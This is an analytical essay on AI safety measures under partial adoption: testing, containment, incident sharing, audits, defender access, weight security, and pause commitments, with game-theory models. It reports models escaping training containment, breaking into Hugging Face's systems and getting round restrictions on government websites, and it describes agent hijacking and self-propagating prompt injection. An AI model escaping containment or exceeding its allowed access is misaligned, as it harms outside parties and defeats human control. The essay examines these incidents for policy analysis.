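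The marginal risk argument also depends on which other models a developer takes as given. Suppose the 20 attempts on unprotected models are split between two equally capable ones, and everyone who is blocked switches. If only one of the two adds safeguards, all 100 attempts still succeed, so each developer can truthfully say its own safeguards would change nothing. If both add safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, only 10 succeed. Similarly, a developer might compare each new release only with the previous one. Five releases that are each 5% more capable than the last would each look minor, but together they increase capability by about 28%.

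A refusal can also lead a user to switch to a downloaded model, where no company can see what they do next. This gives developers a reason to investigate suspicious users as well as refuse them, especially those who seem determined enough to switch.

Open-weight models also help defenders, which makes their overall effect harder to judge. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls that overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics within a week, and defenders such as hospitals can't adapt that fast.

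The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones. Starting with the closed models makes sense while they are the most capable. But a review of an open-weight model only helps if it happens before release.

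## Which safety measures work even if only some developers adopt them?

Companies can protect people even if some developers stay out by testing their own models, containing them during training, sharing warnings, publishing safety research, letting outsiders check their work, and giving defenders early access to powerful models. These measures mostly prevent harm that would not move to another company. An accident that OpenAI prevents does not happen elsewhere instead, whereas a person OpenAI refuses to help can try another company's model. Securing model weights can prevent theft or shift it to another company, because thieves can choose their target.

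### Testing models and fixing the flaws

A developer that finds and repairs a flaw in its product makes that product's users safer, whatever other companies do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that the US government's CAISI found in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The testers first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a hijacking attack, which diverts an AI agent from its user's task. The combination could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. It worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

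A similar flaw in a rival's agent would endanger the rival's users but would not put ChatGPT's users at risk again. However, CAISI ran these attacks on the released product, so real users had been at risk for a short time.

Britain's AISI started earlier. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some of the guardrails and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. AISI looked for a way through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

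The benefit of AISI's work depends more on what other developers do than the benefit of CAISI's work does. A hijacker harms the person using the agent, so fixing the agent protects that person. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for another model with weaker safeguards.

Testing also has to affect what the company does next. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the framework required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI's own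 leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Even careful testing misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. When a limited number of staff began to use it, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

### Containing and monitoring models during training

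A model can cause harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face even if no other developer had improved its own.

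A less serious escape followed on 20 September. A model in training found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

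OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one for the model that had escaped. Because the pause was meant to repair OpenAI's own systems, it could succeed whether or not rivals stopped too, whereas a pause meant to slow the whole field depends much more on rivals taking part.

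The company described its new rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include the following:

- Frontier models train without any connection to the internet, behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find weak points.
- A monitoring system watches everything these models do in research. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts the security staff and stops the work automatically.
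- A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In September the slow part came before the order, between the alert and the decision to stop, so the automatic stop may matter more than the faster switch. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as new problems appear.

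The rules also cost money. A monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This cost tempts developers to free ride, although a developer that has just had a public accident also has its own reputation to protect.

As in the earlier accident calculation, each company that contains its models removes its own share of the risk, and a holdout's share remains.

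### Sharing incident reports and warnings

A warning from one developer lets others fix a problem before it harms them. In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information covered: flaws in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous new capabilities.

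Suppose each of the six members discovers ten different jailbreaks a year. If they share them, each can block all 60 instead of only the ten it found. If a seventh developer stays out, the members miss the ten it discovers but can still block 60, while the seventh can block only its own ten.

The holdout therefore loses more than the members do. Economists call this kind of benefit a club good, because members can withhold it from outsiders. Exclusion gives a developer a reason to join that it wouldn't have with a public good, but it also leaves the holdout's users with weaker protection, and they had no say in the decision.

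Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used the shared information to write guidance and build test sets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum gives no figures for warnings sent or attacks prevented, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It plans to try sharing with non-member developers, which would protect more people but remove some of the pressure on them to join.

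Public disclosure provides the clearest sign that warnings help. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and August and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. A developer with no reason to look could easily have missed three incidents in so many runs.

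A developer can still report an incident late or not at all. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September. Existing rules do not reliably prevent this. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research institute GovAI. GovAI also points out that the European Union does not require an independent investigation after a company reports an incident.

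Companies also have legal worries about sharing. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, and the government might publish information that companies give it voluntarily. In testimony to the US Congress, the Forum's director asked for clearer guidance on both issues (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) similarly argued for protections that would encourage developers to share.

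Other gaps concern who takes part. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an alliance including Nvidia, which is not a member of the Forum, announced plans in August for its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Two channels will reach more companies than one, but a warning in one may not reach the other. Neither is likely to receive reports of every incident involving downloaded models. Matias and Zhang, who argue for incident reporting that does not depend on the frontier developers, cite researchers in Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

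### Publishing safety research and tools

Published research follows the best-shot rule, so a holdout takes nothing away from the others unless it would itself have made the discovery.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a study of a form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In simulations, these instructions could make the agent copy them into its own output, where they might infect the next agent. OpenAI had seen no effects outside its simulations, but it published the result because the attack was new. A developer in any country can now test its agents for this weakness without discovering it first.

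Procedures can spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. The company has published its first guidelines for writing one, and rivals are free to copy them.

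The best-shot rule applies to knowledge of a safety method but not to its use. A holdout can read about a monitoring system for free, but running one may add a fifth to the cost of the work it covers. The cost of using a method is therefore a better guide to whether a holdout will adopt it than the quality of the research behind it. A cheap test for a known weakness has a fair chance of spreading, and a much better one than a method that slows every training run.

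Developers also keep some results private, because a detailed account of an attack can help attackers. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum intends to share some of its tools only with selected organisations. Free riding may also leave research short of money. The Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations by June 2026, according to Meserole. That is a small sum for six of the world's richest technology developers, though each also pays for its own research. Meserole does not say what the research has achieved, so there is less evidence of results for research than for testing.

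### Outside audits and staff who raise concerns

Employees and outside auditors can reveal problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer to hide. For example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the non-profit evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research each published a report, and the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its own investigation. According to GovAI, voluntary investigations of this kind identified concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions open. An auditor who depends on a company for access can examine only what the company agrees to show.

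Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026). Such access makes it harder for a company to steer an evaluator away from a problem, but the company can still withdraw it. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California announced proposals in November 2026 that include independent monitors inside AI companies. If the proposals became law, a company could no longer decline to have a monitor.

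OpenAI's disclosure policy allows any employee to propose that the company make an incident public. If staff disagree, the company's own safety advisory group decides. The policy does not by itself protect employees from dismissal or other retaliation, so an employee who fears for their job may never make the proposal. The argument for protecting staff rests mostly on the reasoning that insiders see problems first, because there is no documented case of its benefit comparable to the repair of ChatGPT Agent.

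Outside audits expose problems at each company that accepts them, even if another company refuses. But the companies most willing to be audited may have the least to hide. If four of five developers accept audits and the most careless one refuses, the audits could miss most of the serious problems.

### Giving defenders early access

Some developers, like Anthropic with Project Glasswing, let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Once defenders fix a flaw and users install the fix, attackers cannot exploit that flaw with any model, including one from a developer that refused to join the commitments. OpenAI calls the current period a "defender's window", in which defenders may have a temporary advantage.

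OpenAI's work on PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, shows how this can work. For about two months in 2026, the company coordinated volunteers, researchers and security firms to deal with two critical flaws. The security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, through the Patch the Planet programme. Another company, Wiz, reported both independently. PHP's maintainers then led the repairs. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース11選* (2026) reports that the flaw Calif found was fixed before the public learned of it.

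Two companies found the same flaw separately, which suggests that an attacker could have found it too. The repair was therefore probably useful, although nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented.

On 21 October OpenAI also promised defenders with few resources $1 billion of subsidised access to its models through its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders programme. That figure is the value of the access, so a hospital or town council could not spend it on staff. Such organisations may need people to install fixes as much as they need a model to find flaws. Meserole considers small operators in water, energy, health care and local government especially vulnerable, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled attackers used to ignore.

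The length of the early access also matters. Google gave trusted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and released it generally 13 days later. In Google's tests, the model completed all twelve simulated cyberattacks, compared with five for the previous generation. At the rate of 150 repairs a month used in the earlier example, defenders could fix about 65 of 1,000 serious flaws in 13 days. Google continued a separate programme for defenders after the general release, when other customers could also use the model.

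A holdout that releases an equally capable model to everyone ends this period early, but it cannot reverse the repairs already made.

### The mixed case of model weights

Each company's security protects its own model, but a thief who wants a capable model needs to steal only one. If several developers have equally capable models, the public's safety therefore depends largely on the developer with the weakest security.

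Suppose five companies have equally good models. A determined thief has a 5% chance of stealing the weights from each of the first four and a 40% chance of stealing them from the fifth. A thief who can attack only one company chooses the fifth. The table also shows the chance that a thief who can attack all five succeeds at least once, if the attempts are independent.

| Security at the five companies | Thief attacks only the weakest | Thief attacks all five |
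|---|---|---|
| Four at 5%, one at 40% | 40% | 51% |
| Four improve to 1%, one stays at 40% | 40% | 42% |
| All five at 5% | 5% | 23% |

Further improvements at the four careful companies make no difference against the first thief and little against the second. Raising the weakest company to the standard of the others helps much more against both.

This result depends on the models being equally capable. If one company has a model far ahead of the rest, a thief who wants it has to get past that company's security, whatever the others do. The protection lasts until a less secure rival catches up. It also ends if someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because a thief can then download it. For hacking ability, AISI's estimate of the lag suggests this could take only a few months.

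Unlike with most public goods, companies have a strong private reason to pay for weight security, because stolen weights could let a competitor avoid years of expensive research. OpenAI (2025) reported strict access controls, test attacks on its own systems by staff and outsiders, and payments to people who report flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. These measures are worthwhile for OpenAI even if a rival is careless. But a company will normally spend only enough to protect its own business, which may be less than the public needs.

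A developer can also copy much of a stronger model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher", and the student does not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Weight security does not prevent this, because the weights never leave the teacher's servers. Companies have to detect suspicious users instead, which OpenAI does by combining evidence from several accounts. The copier needs only one good teacher, so this problem also nearly follows the minimum rule.

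Once a flaw is repaired, attackers cannot exploit it, even with a distilled model. Meserole therefore went too far in arguing that efforts to secure American critical infrastructure will be ineffective unless someone also deals with hostile distillation. But distillation is a good reason not to rely on weight security alone.

### Do these measures protect only a company's own customers?

Testing by a careful developer does more for its own customers than for people exposed to a holdout's models. The repair to ChatGPT Agent mainly helped that product's users, and a careless rival's customers benefited only if the rival learned from it.

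The objection is much weaker for the other measures. Containment protects outsiders such as Hugging Face and the two companies that Anthropic warned. The PHP repairs protect people who visit websites that use PHP, even if they don't know that the sites use it or that an AI model helped to fix it. Published research can also help a holdout's customers if the holdout uses it.

A careful developer's safety measures also protect people who aren't its customers, but the more serious problem is that a careless developer can harm people who never use its products. A hospital that buys only from careful companies can still be attacked by a model that escaped from a developer that refused to join. Partial adoption lowers this risk but cannot remove it.

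### When a holdout's growth wears the benefit away

The amount of protection that remains depends on how the holdout grows. Suppose the industry carries out 100 units of activity, such as tasks for customers, and each unit causes 1 unit of harm at a careful company and 10 at a careless one. If no company takes precautions, total harm is 1,000 units. If careful companies carry out 80% of the activity, total harm falls to 280, so their precautions prevent 720 units.

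If the holdout then takes customers from the others until it has half the market, the total harm rises to 550 and the careful companies prevent only 450. If the holdout reaches 80% of the market, they prevent 180. The benefit falls in proportion to the careful companies' market share and disappears only when that share reaches zero.

A holdout can also grow by finding new customers. If the market doubles to 200 units and the holdout gains all the growth, its share rises from 20% to 60%. The careful companies do as much business as before, so their precautions still prevent 720 units of harm. But total harm rises to 1,280, more than the 1,000 at the start without any precautions.

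When a safety measure fixes flaws in a product, the benefit of partial adoption depends on how many customers the adopting developers serve. The benefit of containment measures depends instead on which developers of powerful models adopt them, because a developer with few customers can still have a serious accident in training. If an accident could cause irreversible global damage, preventing it at several companies helps less when a large developer that hasn't adopted the measures is likely to cause one anyway.

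Whether a precaution drives customers away depends partly on its cost. Suppose computing makes up half of a company's costs and the 20% monitoring charge applies to a tenth of its computing. Total costs would rise by 1%, which few customers would notice. If the charge applied to all of its computing, costs would rise by 10%, and a holdout could offer noticeably lower prices. OpenAI has said it will not pass the monitoring cost on to customers, which protects its market share but leaves less money for other things.

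Careful companies may also lower their own standards before they lose many customers. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that refuses to adopt safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own. Relaxing a safeguard against misuse may add little risk if determined users have already switched to the other developer's system. But a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax containment, because it doesn't make OpenAI's models any less likely to escape.

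### The measures compared

Like the chatbot filter in the earlier example, some measures follow more than one rule.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Aggregation rule | What one holdout does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair before release | Flaws that hurt users; misuse | Sum for flaws that hurt users; close to the minimum for determined misuse | Leaves its own users at risk and may give determined misusers an alternative |
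| Containment and monitoring in training | Models that escape or attack outside systems | Sum, weighted by how much risky training each developer does | Leaves its own share of the risk in place |
| Incident reports and warnings | Attacks and failures that could recur elsewhere | Sum, sometimes with a threshold for rare patterns | Withholds its own warnings and may miss those of others |
| Published safety research and tools | Dangers that developers do not yet know how to find or prevent | Best shot | Takes nothing away, unless it would have made the discovery |
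| Outside audits and staff protection | Problems that a company overlooks or hides | Sum | Keeps its own problems hidden |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks on flawed software | Sum of the repairs made in time | Can cut the time short, but cannot undo repairs |
| Security of model weights | Theft of a capable model | Minimum among equally capable models | Can cancel most of the public benefit of the others' security |

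## Can a developer slow down if its rivals do not?

A developer can slow down alone, but the public gains extra time only while the developer's lead lasts. Once a rival that did not slow down catches up, the main effect of further delay is that the developer loses customers.

Most safety pledges burden a company about equally whatever its rivals do. An outside audit, for example, costs the same whether or not anyone else hires an auditor. A pledge to pause or delay puts a company at a greater disadvantage with every rival that carries on, because each of them can overtake it. The benefit of a pause also depends on rivals, since attackers can use any equally capable model that a rival releases. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 largely avoided this problem because it was meant to repair OpenAI's own containment.

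### What a six-month lead can buy

Suppose company A has a new model with a dangerous ability, and its closest rival will release a model with the same ability in six months.

| A waits | A releases in | Extra time before anyone releases | A's position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Month 0 | None | 6 months ahead |
| 3 months | Month 3 | 3 months | 3 months ahead |
| 9 months | Month 9 | 6 months | 3 months behind |

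If a developer waits and its rivals do not, the public gains extra time equal to the developer's wait or its lead, whichever is shorter. For example, if a developer with a six-month lead waits nine months, defenders get only six extra months to prepare, because its rivals have caught up by then.

If there are several rivals, the extra time gained by waiting depends only on the nearest one that keeps going, but every rival that overtakes A adds to its losses. Suppose A permanently loses a fifth of its original customers to each rival that overtakes it. If A waits nine months, it loses 20% of those customers if one rival overtakes it and 60% if three do. If it waits three months, it loses none, because nobody has caught up yet.

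Waiting can also make A's own model safer, and this benefit lasts after the rival catches up. Suppose each developer's model has an 8% chance of causing a serious accident without further safety work, and every three months of that work halves the chance. A does this work while it waits, and the rival does none. The risk of at least one accident is 15.4% if A doesn't wait, 11.7% if it waits three months and 8.9% if it waits nine, with nearly all of that 8.9% coming from the rival's model.

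A six-month lead is unusually long. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to wait if it is sure the other will wait too. A race between AI developers can be either game, depending on how much a disaster would hurt the developers themselves.

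Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they finish together, they split it. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. If either or both race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows average earnings, first when a disaster destroys only the prize and then when it also costs each developer 400.

| Choices | Disaster destroys only the prize | Disaster also costs each developer 400 |
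|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races, one waits | Racer 80, waiter 0 | Racer 0, waiter −80 |
| Both race | 40 each | −40 each |

In the middle column, racing earns 80 instead of 50 against a developer that waits, and 40 instead of 0 against one that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone will not stop the race. In the right-hand column, a developer whose rival waits earns 50 by waiting and 0 by racing. If the rival races, racing is still better, because a developer that waits loses both the prize and the 400. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to wait. If there were four rivals and one racer were enough to start a race with the same payoffs, each rival would have to be at least 82% likely to wait for waiting to be the better choice.

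Some of what AI companies said in 2026 fits an assurance game. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But a company that intends to race could easily make the same endorsement, since it also gains if its rivals slow down.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry for a less hopeful reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If such a company would rather have everyone race than have everyone wait, it has no reason to join a mutual promise to wait. The leaders could be in an assurance game with one another and still have such a rival behind them.

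### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies when a pledge can make safe behaviour spread. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Developers who finish together share the prize.

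The next table shows the model's payoffs when s = 1.5 and the prize is worth an average of 100 per round to a safe developer that wins alone. It leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way. The model averages earnings over time, so a developer that finishes in two-thirds of the time gets 150 per round from the same prize. A 20% chance of disaster reduces the expected value to 120 per round.

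| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

When the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s (33% here), both developers do better if both are safe than if neither is. But developers in the model copy whichever strategy does better, and safe behaviour spreads without help only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers mostly end up unsafe, although they would do better if all were safe. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they are in an assurance game, but safety is a developer's better choice only if it is at least 82% confident that the other will be safe too.

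Han and colleagues then let developers make a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. There are five strategies:

- Pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others.
- Pledge and cheat.
- Refuse to pledge and act unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge but act safely anyway.

Developers using the first two strategies take precautions only if the other side also pledges, which protects them from open refusers. At a 60% chance of disaster, two developers that keep their pledge earn 50 each. When one of them meets an open refuser, it drops its precautions and both earn 30. The refuser doesn't get the 60 it would have earned against a developer that always takes precautions, so others have no reason to copy it.

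Cheats can still exploit a pledge, so the model includes sanctions. Punishment slows both the cheat and the developer that punishes it, but usually slows the cheat more. In one version, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. When punishment slows both equally, some cheats survive. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes cheats instead, but the honest developer then loses no speed.

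Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour spreads when the danger is moderate, developers can make their own precautions conditional on their partner's pledge, and punishment hurts developers that break their pledge much more than it hurts the punisher. When the danger is high, most developers act safely without a pledge. When it is low, most refuse to pledge and take risks, which the researchers count as a good outcome because the developers earn more that way. They call it over-regulation to punish all risk-taking, even by developers that never pledged, because this can suppress those gains.

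That conclusion assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is hard to accept for frontier AI. At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 120 between them, compared with 100 for two safe ones. If a disaster also caused a public loss of 100, the expected public loss would be 20, which would cancel the whole gain. Any larger loss would make the "over-regulation" worthwhile.

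We can also learn little from the model about holdouts in a small industry, because its developers race only in pairs. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players, but leave pledges among larger groups to later work. A pledging developer paired with a refuser becomes unsafe, which protects its earnings but leaves the public with two unsafe developers. In the model this matters less after many races, because refusers see that they earn less and change strategy, but frontier developers may get only one race. The model also assumes that no developer starts with a lead and that everyone can see who cheated.

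### How rivals entered the companies' own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe this as a commitment to pause.

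Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The new version separates "the mitigations that we plan to pursue regardless of what others do" from a more ambitious list that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

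Karnofsky, who led the revision but wrote in a personal capacity, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to judge its models safe. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, perhaps for years, with little benefit to the public if others continued. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not dangerous, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a company that has promised to stop if it finds danger has a reason not to find it, and that reason is stronger when more of its rivals would continue.

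Karnofsky also denied that such policies were ever meant to make a careful company stop alone. METR, the evaluator that helped develop the idea in 2023, had suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if other developers' progress made the risk unacceptably high and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The company would have to say openly that continuing was no longer safe.

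Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the promise differently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that if the promise had always depended on rivals, the policy "could have said that directly". The commenter also objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought it more honest to withdraw the commitment openly than to break it silently later, but wrote that Anthropic was now "basically giving up on hard commitments". Mowshowitz reported that others asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

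Karnofsky's argument about the pressure on risk assessment and the critics' argument about trust are both persuasive. In an assurance game, rivals will have little confidence in a company's promise to wait if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. The company could instead promise to pause if named rivals did the same. That would protect it from being the only one to stop, much as the conditional pledge does in the model, and rivals would know what they had to do.

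In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined what the framework requires and what it only permits. They found that it lets OpenAI's chief executive approve or reject the advice of the company's safety group, with oversight from a board committee. They concluded that the chief executive could release models with more dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so". On this reading, the strength of the conditions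 attached to the clause depends on the people who apply them.

OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards more than speed, but it can set off a similar chain of reactions. If four developers each have such a clause and a fifth releases a dangerous model without safeguards, all four may relax their own safeguards. Unlike in an ordinary race, OpenAI promised to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know when it happened.

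Anthropic slowed down even after dropping its commitment to pause. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the company did this mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, though Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought the true figure was slightly higher. Either way, a delay in one stage of training can be much longer than the resulting delay in what the company can build.

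### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, noted that they wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down later, and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. This is a sensible first step in an assurance game, because a developer needs some way to check before it can be sure that a rival has slowed down.

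In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought the second would need government support because some forms of coordination among competitors are legally difficult.

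*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit". The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

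The waiting period differs from a general pause because the company can keep training models and doing research with its older ones. Lifland estimated how much time the different measures would gain. The table's first milestone is AI that can fully automate AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
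|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with very uncertain results, and the first row rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. They suggest that the voluntary version has some value, but that the legal one would gain several times as much. A law would also remove the fear that a domestic rival would carry on. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

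OpenAI has taken a similar view. In June, its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

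David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that big developers could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $20 million compliance cost, for example, would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

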